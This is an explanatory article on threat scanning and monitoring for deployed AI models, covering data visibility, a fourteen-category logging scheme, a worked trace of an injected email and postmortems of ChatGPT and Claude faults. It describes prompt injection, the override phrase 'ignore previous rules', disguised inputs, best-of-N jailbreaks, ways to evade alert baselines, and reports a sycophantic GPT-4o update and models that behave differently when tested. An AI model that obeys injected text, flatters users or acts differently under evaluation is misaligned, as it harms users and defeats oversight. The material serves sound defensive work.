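# Continuous threat scanning and vulnerability monitoring for deployed AI models

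## What firms watch once an AI model is in use

A deployed AI model is a model in real use, together with the software that serves it, such as the assistant in a bank's chat window or the program that sorts a company's incoming mail. The firm that supplies the model is the provider, and a firm that builds it into its own product or process is the deployer. Both keep watching the system after release because outsiders attack it, some users misuse it, and ordinary faults appear. Threat scanning means searching a running system's traffic for signs of attack, and vulnerability monitoring means searching for weaknesses that an attacker could use. The two overlap because a firm may learn of a weakness only by catching someone who is using it.

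Software firms monitored their running systems long before generative AI, and by 2008 many were settling on a common set of practices for doing so, known as DevOps. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define monitoring as any measurement of a system after release. They find that the older tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI needs. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, they describe the field's best practices and vocabulary as nascent.

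### The parts of a system and who can see them

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a company that asks a language model to score whether each candidate's CV meets the requirements of a job.

The model is a large set of numbers, fixed in training, that a computer uses to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The deployer's software puts a system prompt, the standing instructions for the job, before each request. It then fetches documents when the request arrives, here the CV and perhaps the job advertisement, and adds them too. Tools are functions that the model's output can trigger, such as booking an interview or sending an email. The model writes out the call, and ordinary software carries it out. If the results go back into the prompt and the model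 uses them to choose its next step, the system is an agent. There may also be a gateway between the company's applications and the model, which is software that passes requests to one or more models and often holds the access keys. All of this runs on servers, which may belong to the deployer, the provider or a cloud company.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also counts stored memories, monitoring software and human operators as parts of the system, because the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that is allowed to write to a database.

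No single party sees the full record of how a deployed model is used. A user, such as a recruiter, sees the question and answer but usually not the system prompt or the full text that the software retrieved. The deployer can record its own instructions, documents and tool calls, but if it rents the model, it cannot inspect the model's internals. The provider may see prompts and answers from thousands of customers, which no deployer can, but it doesn't see what happens next. For example, when Claude operates a computer on a customer's behalf, the screenshots and files stay in the customer's environment, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. OpenAI warns that data sent to an outside tool server falls under that server's own retention policy.

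Which company can detect an attack on a model can depend on where the customer bought access. Anthropic handles customers' data itself on its own interface and on Microsoft's Foundry platform. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, the data is handled by AWS, Amazon's cloud division. AWS copies each provider's software into accounts that the provider cannot enter, so the provider sees neither the logs nor the prompts. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS's *Data retention* says that AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have people review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Anthropic does not receive the content. AWS once offered a setting that allowed Bedrock to share customers' data with model providers, but it now calls that setting legacy and shares nothing under it.

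How long firms keep the data matters as much as who holds it. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These may include prompts, responses and automated scores, though approved customers can have their content left out. Anthropic long offered some business customers zero retention, meaning it stored no prompts or answers after replying. In June 2026 it began to require 30 days of storage for its most capable models, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled path, for instance after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes one exception, a temporary zero-retention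 option for eligible customers, who are to move later to a scheme in which monitoring data can stay in cloud storage they control.

Responsibility is split in a similar way. Microsoft is responsible for the whole stack in its finished Copilot products, but shares responsibility with customers who build their own applications on Azure AI. Participants in the NIST workshops pointed out to Rao and colleagues that employers' monitoring misses some use because staff ask AI services work questions through personal accounts.

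### Code flaws, wrong settings and learned weaknesses

A vulnerability is a weakness an attacker can use, and how a firm finds and repairs one depends on where it lies.

Some vulnerabilities lie in code. The classic case is SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never executes the text. A firm that installs the corrected code removes the flaw. An international programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, called a CVE, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. For example, CVE-2020-29380 concerns a product's use of an unencrypted protocol.

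Other weaknesses are configuration errors, in which the software works as written but someone has set it up unsafely. For example, Bedrock customers can log everything that goes into and comes out of a model. The security company Trend Micro points out that because this log holds complete prompts and responses, the customer must own the storage and block public access to it. Otherwise, a log kept for security could expose the data. Public notices rarely help firms find such errors. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), an insecure default setting should count as a vulnerability, but a well-documented change that an authorised user makes should not. Firms therefore have to check their own settings for mistakes.

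The remaining weaknesses lie in the model's learned behaviour, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. If a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, the model may comply. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many such failures to a design in which language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. David C argues that the problem may never be fully fixed, because the model only predicts the next token and has no inherent way to distinguish an instruction from other text. Training can make the model less likely to obey the hidden sentence. A filter can block the best-known wording, but an attacker can keep rephrasing it.

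The remaining option is to limit the damage. David C relays a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. A stranger isn't allowed to send email from the company's account, so a model reading the stranger's CV shouldn't be allowed to either.

The CVE system is not well suited to such weaknesses. CVE Program rules don't allow refusing an identifier merely because the technology is AI, but they advise against treating a way around a detector as a vulnerability unless the product claims to detect that specific pattern. A new wording that gets past a general filter would therefore probably not receive a CVE identifier, and a firm that relied on public identifiers alone would not learn of it.

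### Attacks, misuse and unintended faults

The hidden sentence in the CV is a prompt injection, which means hostile instructions in content that a model reads and follows instead of its user's instructions. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards forbid, as when someone asks it to play a chemist in a novel to get a recipe it would otherwise refuse to give. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that the terms overlap, since an injection can be used to jailbreak a model. An injection can also be used for other purposes, such as stealing data or misusing a tool.

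Defenders use classifiers, red teaming and threat intelligence. A classifier is a model that scores inputs or outputs for signs of attack or misuse. For example, it might score each incoming CV from 0 to 1 and hold back any that score above 0.9. Red teaming is attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, for instance by having staff submit a hundred doctored CVs and counting how many get an interview. Threat intelligence is organised knowledge of who attacks, what methods they use and what signs identify them, such as a note that one fraud ring always hides its instructions in white text at the bottom of page two.

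These methods serve different purposes, which the literature groups in different ways. Rao and colleagues put attacks and misuse under security monitoring, and faults under functionality (whether the system still works as intended) and operations (whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure). Vassilev and colleagues treat misuse as a separate goal for attackers, alongside disrupting a system, corrupting its output and stealing information from it. They do not include plain inaccuracy in their catalogue.

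Attacks, misuse and faults are worth separating because they harm different people. In an attack on the recruiting system, a candidate deceives the company. In misuse, a recruiter with a valid account has the model write fraudulent job offers that harm strangers, even though the system may be working perfectly. In a fault, an update cuts off the last page of every CV, and good candidates get low scores without anyone intending it. These problems also need different checks, because a detector for hostile wording would miss the cut pages and a check on response times would miss the fraud.

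An attack and an ordinary fault can produce the same signal. David C advises firms to look into failed tool calls, because attackers have to refine their methods and their early attempts often fail. A broken update can cause them too, so someone has to investigate the cause.

### Why tests before release are not enough

Providers and deployers test their systems before release. These tests catch many problems, but they have limits that more of the same testing does not remove.

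Testing can miss failures because the same input can produce different outputs. Suppose a forbidden request has a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt, independent of the others. A tester who tries it 50 times has a 78 per cent chance of seeing no failure (0.995 to the power of 50), while an attacker who tries 500 times has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. Independence is a simplification, but people do attack this way. Anthropic describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times until one version gets through. A reviewer who saw only one of those requests might not find it suspicious, so the firm wants to analyse them together.

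Real inputs also differ from test inputs. Testers work in controlled settings with questions they thought to ask, while the public submits odd file formats, writes in other languages and uses the model in ways no one planned for. Rao and colleagues add that some models have been able to tell when they were being tested, so they may behave differently in tests than in use.

Attackers also adapt to defences. One of the adversaries Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe can submit many queries and use the answers to improve the attack. A fixed set of test prompts measures resistance to older methods, and attackers have every reason to try new ones once a defence blocks those.

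Finally, the system itself changes, and sometimes the firm that changes it is not the one that tested it. Participants in the NIST workshops complained of having to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and with new features in AI they already used. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic added three successive versions of Fable to its list of models with special safeguards. A deployer that moves to a new version, or whose supplier changes a filter or a tool, is running a system it has not fully tested.

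### From a signal to a checked repair

Monitoring relies on telemetry, the data that a running system records about itself. A log is a dated record of single events, such as the software fetching a certain CV at 9:14. A metric is a number followed over time, such as the share of tool calls that fail each minute. A trace links every step taken to answer one request, from the recruiter's click through the document search and the model's answer to the calendar booking. Engineers call each step a span. Anthropic lets customers export spans in OpenTelemetry, an open standard, to a monitoring service of their choice. Engineers can see from a metric that something has changed without being able to tell why. To find the cause, they usually need the logs and, for an AI agent, also the trace, because an agent's steps vary from one run to the next.

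A firm uses this material in a cycle of observing, detecting and investigating. It first decides what to record and records it. A rule, a classifier or a person then flags a problem, such as a CV that scored 98 out of 100 although it lists none of the required skills. An analyst opens the trace, finds a sentence hidden in white text on a white page, and searches earlier applications for the same sentence. The search can go back only as far as the stored records. If the provider deletes its copy after 30 days and the deployer kept none, an attack that began in the spring may appear in the autumn to have begun only a month earlier.

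The repair depends on the weakness. The firm patches a code flaw and corrects a wrong setting. To counter the hidden sentence, it might strip invisible text from incoming files, disable the model's email tool while the model reads them, and retrain the classifier on the new example. Microsoft describes a wider security cycle that also includes protecting systems before an attack and restoring what was damaged afterwards.

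The last step is to check the repair. Resubmitting the original CV shows only that the system now resists that one CV. A better check also includes reworded versions, and honest CVs to make sure the new filter does not reject them. Under CVE Program rules, the insecurity left by an incomplete fix may receive its own identifier. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends regular security assessments while a model is in service and a documented review of every change to training data, code and configuration. For a learned weakness, most of the work is repeating these assessments, because each repair makes the next attack less likely to succeed but does not remove the weakness.

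## A logging scheme for fourteen kinds of attack on AI applications

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for deciding what an AI application should log, since analysts can investigate only what has been recorded. The idea comes from endpoint detection and response, in which a security team continuously watches a company's computers and assumes that some attacks will succeed. AI applications need their own logs because they often fail without any visible error. Ordinary software tends to crash or return an error code, but an assistant that has followed instructions in a hostile email may finish its work normally.

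### Eight stages and fourteen threats

The scheme follows a request through eight stages. A user submits the request (stage 1). The client, the program that coordinates the work, looks up the available tools (stage 2) through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The client then sends the request and the tool list to the model (stage 3). The application may also fetch documents or stored memories at this point, in a side step labelled 3*. The model returns a plan or a tool call (stage 4), and the client runs the tool (stage 5). The client then assembles a final prompt from the results (stage 6), receives the model's response (stage 7) and delivers it to the user (stage 8). An agent may repeat stages 3 to 5 many times before it finishes.

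Zhang and colleagues sort threats into fourteen categories from a forthcoming Singaporean technical reference. They list 43 ways these threats can enter. For nearly all 43, they also list the stages where each appears and the data worth recording there. The table gives one example per category.

| Threat | Example | Something to record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A web page tells an agent to make a payment | Source and hash of each document |
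| Adversarial inputs | Invisible characters break up a forbidden word | Number of invisible characters |
| Response manipulation | Harmless-looking prompts lead gradually to a harmful one | Safety score of every turn |
| Denial of service and unbounded loops | One request sets off endless searches | Steps and tokens per request |
| Live data poisoning | Fake ratings promote a fraudulent seller | Origin and timing of ratings |
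| Live model poisoning | An intruder replaces the model file | Hash of the file before loading |
| Sensitive data leakage | A staff assistant reveals a salary | User, query and document retrieved |
| Cross-context disclosure | One customer gets another's stored answer | Customer ID on the request and on the stored answer |
| Memorisation leakage | Thousands of queries extract training data | Similarity of successive prompts |
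| Model theft | An outsider copies the model through its interface | Volume and pattern of queries |
| Watermark removal | Someone paraphrases text to hide its AI origin | Watermark score before and after |
| Model drift | A faulty update fills a legal index with old cases | Index version and refresh date |
| Misinformation | An assistant gives an old share price as today's | Citations for factual claims |
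| Misuse | A user keeps rewording a refused request | Similarity to refused requests |

Drift and misinformation need no attacker, so the scheme also covers some plain faults. It leaves out attacks during training and ordinary software flaws.

### Injections, disguised inputs, loops and poisoned data

A prompt injection can arrive in the user's message, in a retrieved document or in a tool's output. Zhang and colleagues would check the user's message for phrases such as "ignore previous rules" and for fake separators, such as a row of # signs, that make the model treat the text after them as a new instruction. They would log a retrieved document's source, age, rank in the search results and hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text that changes if even one letter does. If a product review has a different hash from yesterday's, someone has edited it. If requests that retrieve the same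 page keep ending in policy violations, the page is worth checking.

Tool outputs are easier to check when they have a fixed format. A true-or-false field, for example, should not contain a sentence. The paper also treats commands in a tool's output as a strong sign of attack, because tools are supposed to return data. This rule works for a weather service but works badly for an inbox, where legitimate messages often contain requests.

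Adversarial inputs get past filters by disguising their text. An attacker might put invisible, zero-width characters between the letters of "steal". A person can still read the word, but a filter that searches for it won't find it, and the model may receive five tokens instead of one or two. Zhang and colleagues suggest three measurements that need little computation: the number of invisible characters, the number of tokens per character, and the difference between the raw text and a normalised copy. Standard normalisation turns variants such as full-width letters into ordinary ones but leaves zero-width characters in place, so a firm also needs to count invisible characters. That count needs exceptions, because Persian spelling and some emoji use these characters legitimately.

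Some disguised requests contain no odd characters. A person who wants to get past a lock may ask for a scene in a novel about someone entering a restricted room without the key. To catch such requests, the paper proposes converting each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measuring its distance from everyday requests. A large distance shows only that a request is unusual, and the first question from a new department would be unusual too. Disagreement between two checks is better evidence of an attack, for example when a text classifier rates a request harmless but its embedding is close to those of known dangerous requests.

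Unbounded loops waste computing time and money. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker asks for ten tasks with ten subtasks each and a web search for every subtask, all repeated until an impossible task turns up. Each round takes 100 searches, and the loop may never end. The remedy is to compare each planned tool call with earlier ones, which catches an agent that repeats the same search, and to limit steps and tokens, which stops an agent that keeps inventing new searches. The example limit is 100,000 tokens per request. A single limit for all work would be crude, because 100,000 tokens is suspicious for an email summary, but a review of a large program may need far more.

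Live data poisoning corrupts the data a deployed system learns from or retrieves. Suppose a travel agent program learns from ratings which sellers its users prefer. An attacker's fake accounts give five stars whenever the program picks a fraudulent seller and one star when it picks an honest one. Each rating looks ordinary, so the firm has to log where ratings come from and when. A 400 per cent rise in five-star ratings from one region or ratings arriving at fixed intervals would then stand out. For documents, Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing each new version of the search index with the last before the model reads it, looking for mass additions, near-duplicates and unsigned sources.

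### A hostile email in the trace

Suppose Maya asks her company's email assistant to summarise her unread messages. There are twelve. The ninth, from a stranger, contains a line addressed to AI assistants, telling them to forward the latest contract to an outside address and not to mention it. A good trace might look like this:

| Stage | What happens | Fields in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maya asks for a summary | Trace ID; user; time 09:14:02 |
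| 2 | The client lists the tools | Search, read and send; version of the tool list |
| 3–4 | The model plans a search | Model version; hash of the system prompt; 1,900 tokens; cost $0.006 |
| 5 | The search tool returns twelve messages at 09:14:05 | Tool name; arguments (unread only); policy decision (allow); approval (not needed); sender and hash of each message, with message 9 marked "external, first contact" |
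| 3–4 | The model reads the messages and proposes an email | Model version; 9,400 tokens; cost $0.029; tool name (send); arguments (outside address, contract attached) |
| 5 | Policy software holds the email at 09:14:09 | Rule (user did not name this recipient); policy decision (ask); approval (Maya refuses) |
| 6–8 | The client drops message 9 and delivers a summary of the rest | Model version; 9,100 tokens; cost $0.032; total $0.067 |

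The recipient's address in the second tool call reveals the attack. Maya never mentioned that address, and a summary doesn't require sending anything. Nothing before that call would justify an alarm, since strangers write to companies every day, the token counts and costs are normal, and Maya asked for the inbox search.

The hold triggers an alert to the security team. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) recommend that an alert contain the prompt, the retrieved text, the proposed action and a confidence level, so that an analyst can judge it quickly. Meanwhile the system should restrict the agent, for instance by disabling its send tool and revoking its temporary credentials, and preserve the session for investigation. The analyst searches the twelve messages for the address, finds it in the ninth, and uses that message's hash to look for exact copies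 in other mailboxes. If the attacker greeted each recipient by name, every copy has a different hash, so the analyst should also search for the address and the sender.

This trace reveals the attack because the attack required a tool call. If the hidden line had told the assistant to report that a supplier's bank details had changed, it could have put that false claim in the summary. Every tool call would have been legitimate, and the only evidence would have been in the text of the summary and the emails.

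### From traces to a dashboard

A dashboard summarizes thousands of such traces in a few numbers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define an out-of-role action rate, the share of an agent's executed actions that its role does not permit. Maya's assistant never executed the email, so the attack on her would not affect this rate. A firm should therefore also chart the calls that its policy software blocks. Zhang and colleagues add the share of high-impact actions taken without a recorded approval, and the time it takes a person to reverse an automated action. If staff keep cancelling the agent's actions within minutes, either the automation is malfunctioning or someone is exploiting it.

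These numbers mean little without a baseline. Suppose an assistant makes 20,000 tool calls on a normal day and the policy software stops 40 of them, or 0.2 per cent. If the stops are independent, the daily count will typically vary by about six in either direction and will rarely reach 60 by chance. An alert at 60 would catch a mass mailing that caused 100 extra stops, but it would miss the single email to Maya, so a held message to an unknown recipient should raise an alert by itself. Traffic also follows the working week, so Mondays should be compared with other Mondays. If the baseline updates itself, a patient attacker can raise the count a little each week until the new level looks normal. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the content of requests with a fixed, trusted sample, and the same precaution would help here.

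Two further measures are time to detect, from the start of an incident to the alert, and time to contain, from the start until a person or software stops the harm. Both depend heavily on what counts as the start. The policy software held Maya's email four seconds after the assistant retrieved the hostile message. But if that message reached forty mailboxes at 2:10 a.m. and an analyst removed the last copy at 11:30 a.m., containment took more than nine hours.

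Drills avoid this ambiguity because the firm knows when it started them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest injecting a safe incident, such as a prompt that causes an endless loop, timing the automatic shutdown, and reporting the slowest cases alongside the median. Drills make a firm look somewhat better prepared than it is, since it rehearses only the incidents it has thought of.

The same traces can help decide whether an update is safe to release. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define the unsafe action rate as the share of test scenarios in which an agent breaks policy. They suggest blocking any update that raises this rate by more than two percentage points for any type of attack, and elsewhere give 100 trials per type as an example. If the true rate is 10 per cent, though, chance alone moves the result of 100 trials by about three points, so detecting a two-point change with reasonable confidence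 would take nearer 2,000 trials for each version.

### What OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out

A firm that combines logs from several products needs them to use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, the open standard for traces, has been developing such names for generative AI, but they are still unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) found no official release there as of 21 August.

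The conventions cover much of Maya's trace. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has fields for the model requested and the model that answered, the agent's version, token counts, the conversation ID, tool names and arguments, and the ID and relevance score of each retrieved document. It has no dedicated field for a document's hash, the trust level of its source, a policy decision, a person's approval or the cost. A firm can work out the cost from the token counts and a price list, but has to create its own fields for the rest. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* includes token use, duration and streaming speed, which can help detect runaway loops but would not reveal the attack on Maya.

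The default settings matter even more than the missing fields. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, as of April 2026, software should not record prompts, answers or system instructions unless the operator opts in. Tool arguments and retrieved documents are also optional. If Maya's assistant had sent the contract, a log with the default settings could show that it ran the send tool but not who received the email. These defaults are reasonable because the content is often private and bulky. For live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the trace.

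*OTEP*, a May 2026 proposal by GitHub user eeee2345, suggested fields for the security rule that fired, the set of rules it belongs to, its severity, and the action taken (allow, block, warn or ask). A fifth, optional field would link related records. With these fields, a firm could count blocked tool calls across all its security products. A maintainer replied that the work belonged in another repository, and eeee2345 closed the request the same day to continue there.

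### Does the scheme work, and what would it cost to run?

Nobody yet knows how many attacks the scheme would catch. Zhang and colleagues' position paper argues for monitoring and describes what to record, but they did not build the system, run attacks against it, count false alarms or measure its storage use and delay. Their numerical limits are illustrations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's metrics are also proposals. They give formulas but no measurements from a working agent.

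The paper does assess the alternatives, by argument. Red teaming is episodic and shares the blind spots of other tests. A guardrail, meaning a filter or rule that acts on one input, output or sequence of actions, doesn't cover the whole workflow. Better training helps, but no model is perfect. These points support recording the whole workflow, but they don't show that software will detect an attack in the record. Many of the proposed checks are the same pattern searches that guardrails already use, so an attacker who words an email to get past a filter will probably get past the same search in a log. The log's advantage is that an analyst can return to it later, knowing what to look for.

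A company that rents its model cannot record signals from the model's internal activity, its weights or graphics processor memory. Zhang and colleagues call on cloud companies to offer controlled access to enough data for an investigation without exposing the model's internals. Until they do, a deployer can log everything that enters or leaves its own systems and attach the same trace ID to every call, so that an analyst can later match its records with its suppliers'. All the clocks must agree, or the analyst may put the steps in the wrong order.

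Maya's three model calls used 20,400 tokens, or about 80 kilobytes of text at four characters per token. A million such requests a day would need about 80 gigabytes of storage, or 2.4 terabytes over 30 days. Much of that text is repeated, because the same emails appear in the search results and in later prompts. Storing each email once and referring to it by its hash saves space. Many firms cut costs by keeping only a random sample of traces, but a 1 per cent sample would have a 99 per cent chance of discarding Maya's trace. A better plan is to keep the short fields for every request, and the full text for a limited time, or longer when something has raised an alert. OpenTelemetry's design allows this, since software can save a request's content separately even when sampling discards its trace.

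Analysis takes time as well as money. A firm often needs another language model to interpret a long email, and the user has to wait for the result. Zhang and colleagues propose running cheap fixed checks on everything and calling a model only for risky or ambiguous cases. The savings depend on those checks, because messages that pass them don't go to the second model.

Logs can expose sensitive data. In one of the paper's examples, a travel agent program books a flight correctly, but the logging software saves the whole payment request, including the card number and security code, in plain text. The remedy is to mask sensitive fields before the software writes anything to storage, and to track the share it successfully masks. A sudden fall in that share should trigger a serious alert. Passwords and access keys should never enter the prompt. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend instead fetching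 short-lived credentials from a secure store when a tool runs. Hashing card numbers offers only weak protection, because an intruder can hash every possible number and compare the results. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret stored elsewhere, prevents this.

Masking every address in Maya's trace would remove the one field that exposed the attack. A reasonable compromise is to use masked traces for daily work and store the originals separately, where people need approval to read them. People who can read logs are also a risk. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list insiders with access to logs and prompts among their types of attacker, and recommend dividing duties so that no one person controls everything. Firms should also log who reads the logs, and require an employee who repeatedly opens one customer's records to explain why.

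Too many alerts can be as bad as too few. The scheme contains more than 100 signals. If each raised one false alarm a day and an analyst spent ten minutes on each alarm, the work would take almost 17 hours a day, and analysts would soon start closing alerts unread. Zhang and colleagues say that firms should rank alerts by severity, but they give no formula. One approach, which Maya's trace illustrates, is to alert on combinations of signals. An unknown sender and a commanding sentence are weak signals that only need recording. Together with an email to an address that the user never named, they justify waking someone up.

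Finally, an attacker may tamper with the telemetry. Zhang and colleagues imagine a coding agent that chooses program libraries by how often they have worked before. The attacker submits false reports that a secure library keeps failing and a malicious one always succeeds, and the agent begins to recommend the malicious one. A firm can check whether a single customer or access key accounts for most of the reported failures, and can compare the number of events its programs sent with the number that arrived. It should also log changes to its measurement rules, since an intruder could redefine an error code as a success.

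Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend protecting stored records in an append-only log on a separate machine that the agent cannot alter. Each record contains a hash of the one before it, so if an intruder edits record 5, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 6. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the firm should regularly save the latest one somewhere else. Even then, the chain proves only that nobody changed the records after they were written. An intruder who has taken over the assistant's software can make it falsely record that it sent nothing. To catch that, the firm needs a record that the assistant doesn't write, such as the mail server's list of outgoing messages.

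## Faults that reached users of ChatGPT and Claude before the metrics showed them

A log can show that an assistant ran the right tools in the right order without showing whether its answer was good. To judge quality, firms run evaluations (fixed sets of test tasks with scored answers), try new versions on small groups of users, and read complaints. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a postmortem (an account of a failure and its causes) on faults that reached users while these measurements still looked normal.

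### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that it uncritically praised almost any idea and supported outright delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

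According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend and saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has not said what share of users received flattering answers. The number was probably large, because the rollout was complete and, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

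The cause lay in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this change and others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. It calls this an early assessment and describes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

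Before release, the evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the evaluation and trial results. A larger trial would not have helped, because it would only have measured users' preference for flattery more precisely. The trial also counted thumbs-up clicks, a signal that had helped cause the sycophancy.

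OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising that bad behaviour could block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also planned an opt-in trial phase and said it would announce even subtle updates. Almost all of these measures apply before release, and OpenAI announced no new alarm for live conversations in the postmortem.

### Three bugs in the servers behind Claude

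Anthropic's faults lay in the machinery that runs the model. Claude runs on three makes of chip, including Google's TPUs, and in August 2025 three bugs overlapped. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which appeared that September, gives these details:

| Bug | Cause | Dates | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Short requests went to servers meant for texts of up to a million tokens | From 5 August; first fix on 4 September | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first; 16% in the worst hour |
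| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on TPU servers made unlikely tokens probable | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4; no share given |
| Lost tokens | A compiler bug could drop the likeliest next token | From 26 August; last dated rollback on 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4; no share given |

The misrouting affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, sent many more to the wrong servers. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. A low share of misrouted requests can affect that many people because each person sends many messages. For example, if 1 per cent of requests were misrouted independently, someone who sent 36 would have a 30 per cent chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual routing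 was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to reach the same wrong server. Some users got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, so their reports contradicted each other.

The second bug was easier to recognise, since it put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious errors into code.

The third bug was the hardest to diagnose. To write each token, Claude computes a probability for every candidate and picks at random among the most likely. In December 2024 engineers noticed that TPUs sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to steps of the calculation that ran at different numerical precision and so could rank different tokens first. In August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned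 completely wrong ones. Whether it failed depended on how many requests the chip was processing together and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late in the month. Its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's load-balancing change. Users' examples helped engineers separate the three bugs. The engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the third bug and sent it to the compiler's developers.

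Anthropic then built evaluations that better separate working servers from broken ones, added a release check for out-of-place characters, and promised better tools for investigating complaints privately. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live system. This change is the most relevant to the misrouting, because a test sent straight to a healthy server cannot detect that the router is sending customers to a different one.

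### Similar faults in coding tools

Seven months later, Anthropic had to explain another decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April 2026, describes three changes to the software around the model:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code to shorten waiting times. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it was doing things. The change had passed code reviews and automated tests, and engineers needed over a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.
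- On 16 April it told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Weeks of tests had shown no loss of quality. Engineers later removed lines of the system prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The API that other firms use was unaffected, so evaluations run through it would have looked normal. Anthropic credits users' reports and reproducible examples for the diagnosis. It now plans to have more staff use the public version of the product, run broad evaluations on every change to the system prompt, and release risky changes gradually. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had already cancelled their subscriptions and that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses.

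OpenAI's investigation of complaints about its coding agent, Codex, was less conclusive. The Codex team reported on 31 October that it had found several smaller problems but no single large one (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside user, johnzfitch, one fault had been in the released program since 1 October. The user reported its cause and a way to reproduce it on 8 January 2026, more than three months later.

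### How many answers it takes to see a decline

A regression is a drop in quality after a change. Drift is a gradual change that can happen without a new release, such as when users begin to ask harder questions. Both are hard to detect when small, because a measured success rate varies by chance.

Suppose a model completes 90 per cent of tasks and an update lowers this to 89 per cent. A firm grades *n* answers from each version. If the answers are independent, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of the square root of (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.11) ÷ *n*. At 5 per cent significance, the firm raises an alarm only if the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which limits false alarms to 5 per cent. To catch a real fall 80 per cent of the time (80 per cent power), the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The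 one-point fall must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, which gives:

*n* = 2.8² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.11) ÷ 0.01² = 7.84 × 0.1879 ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 14,700

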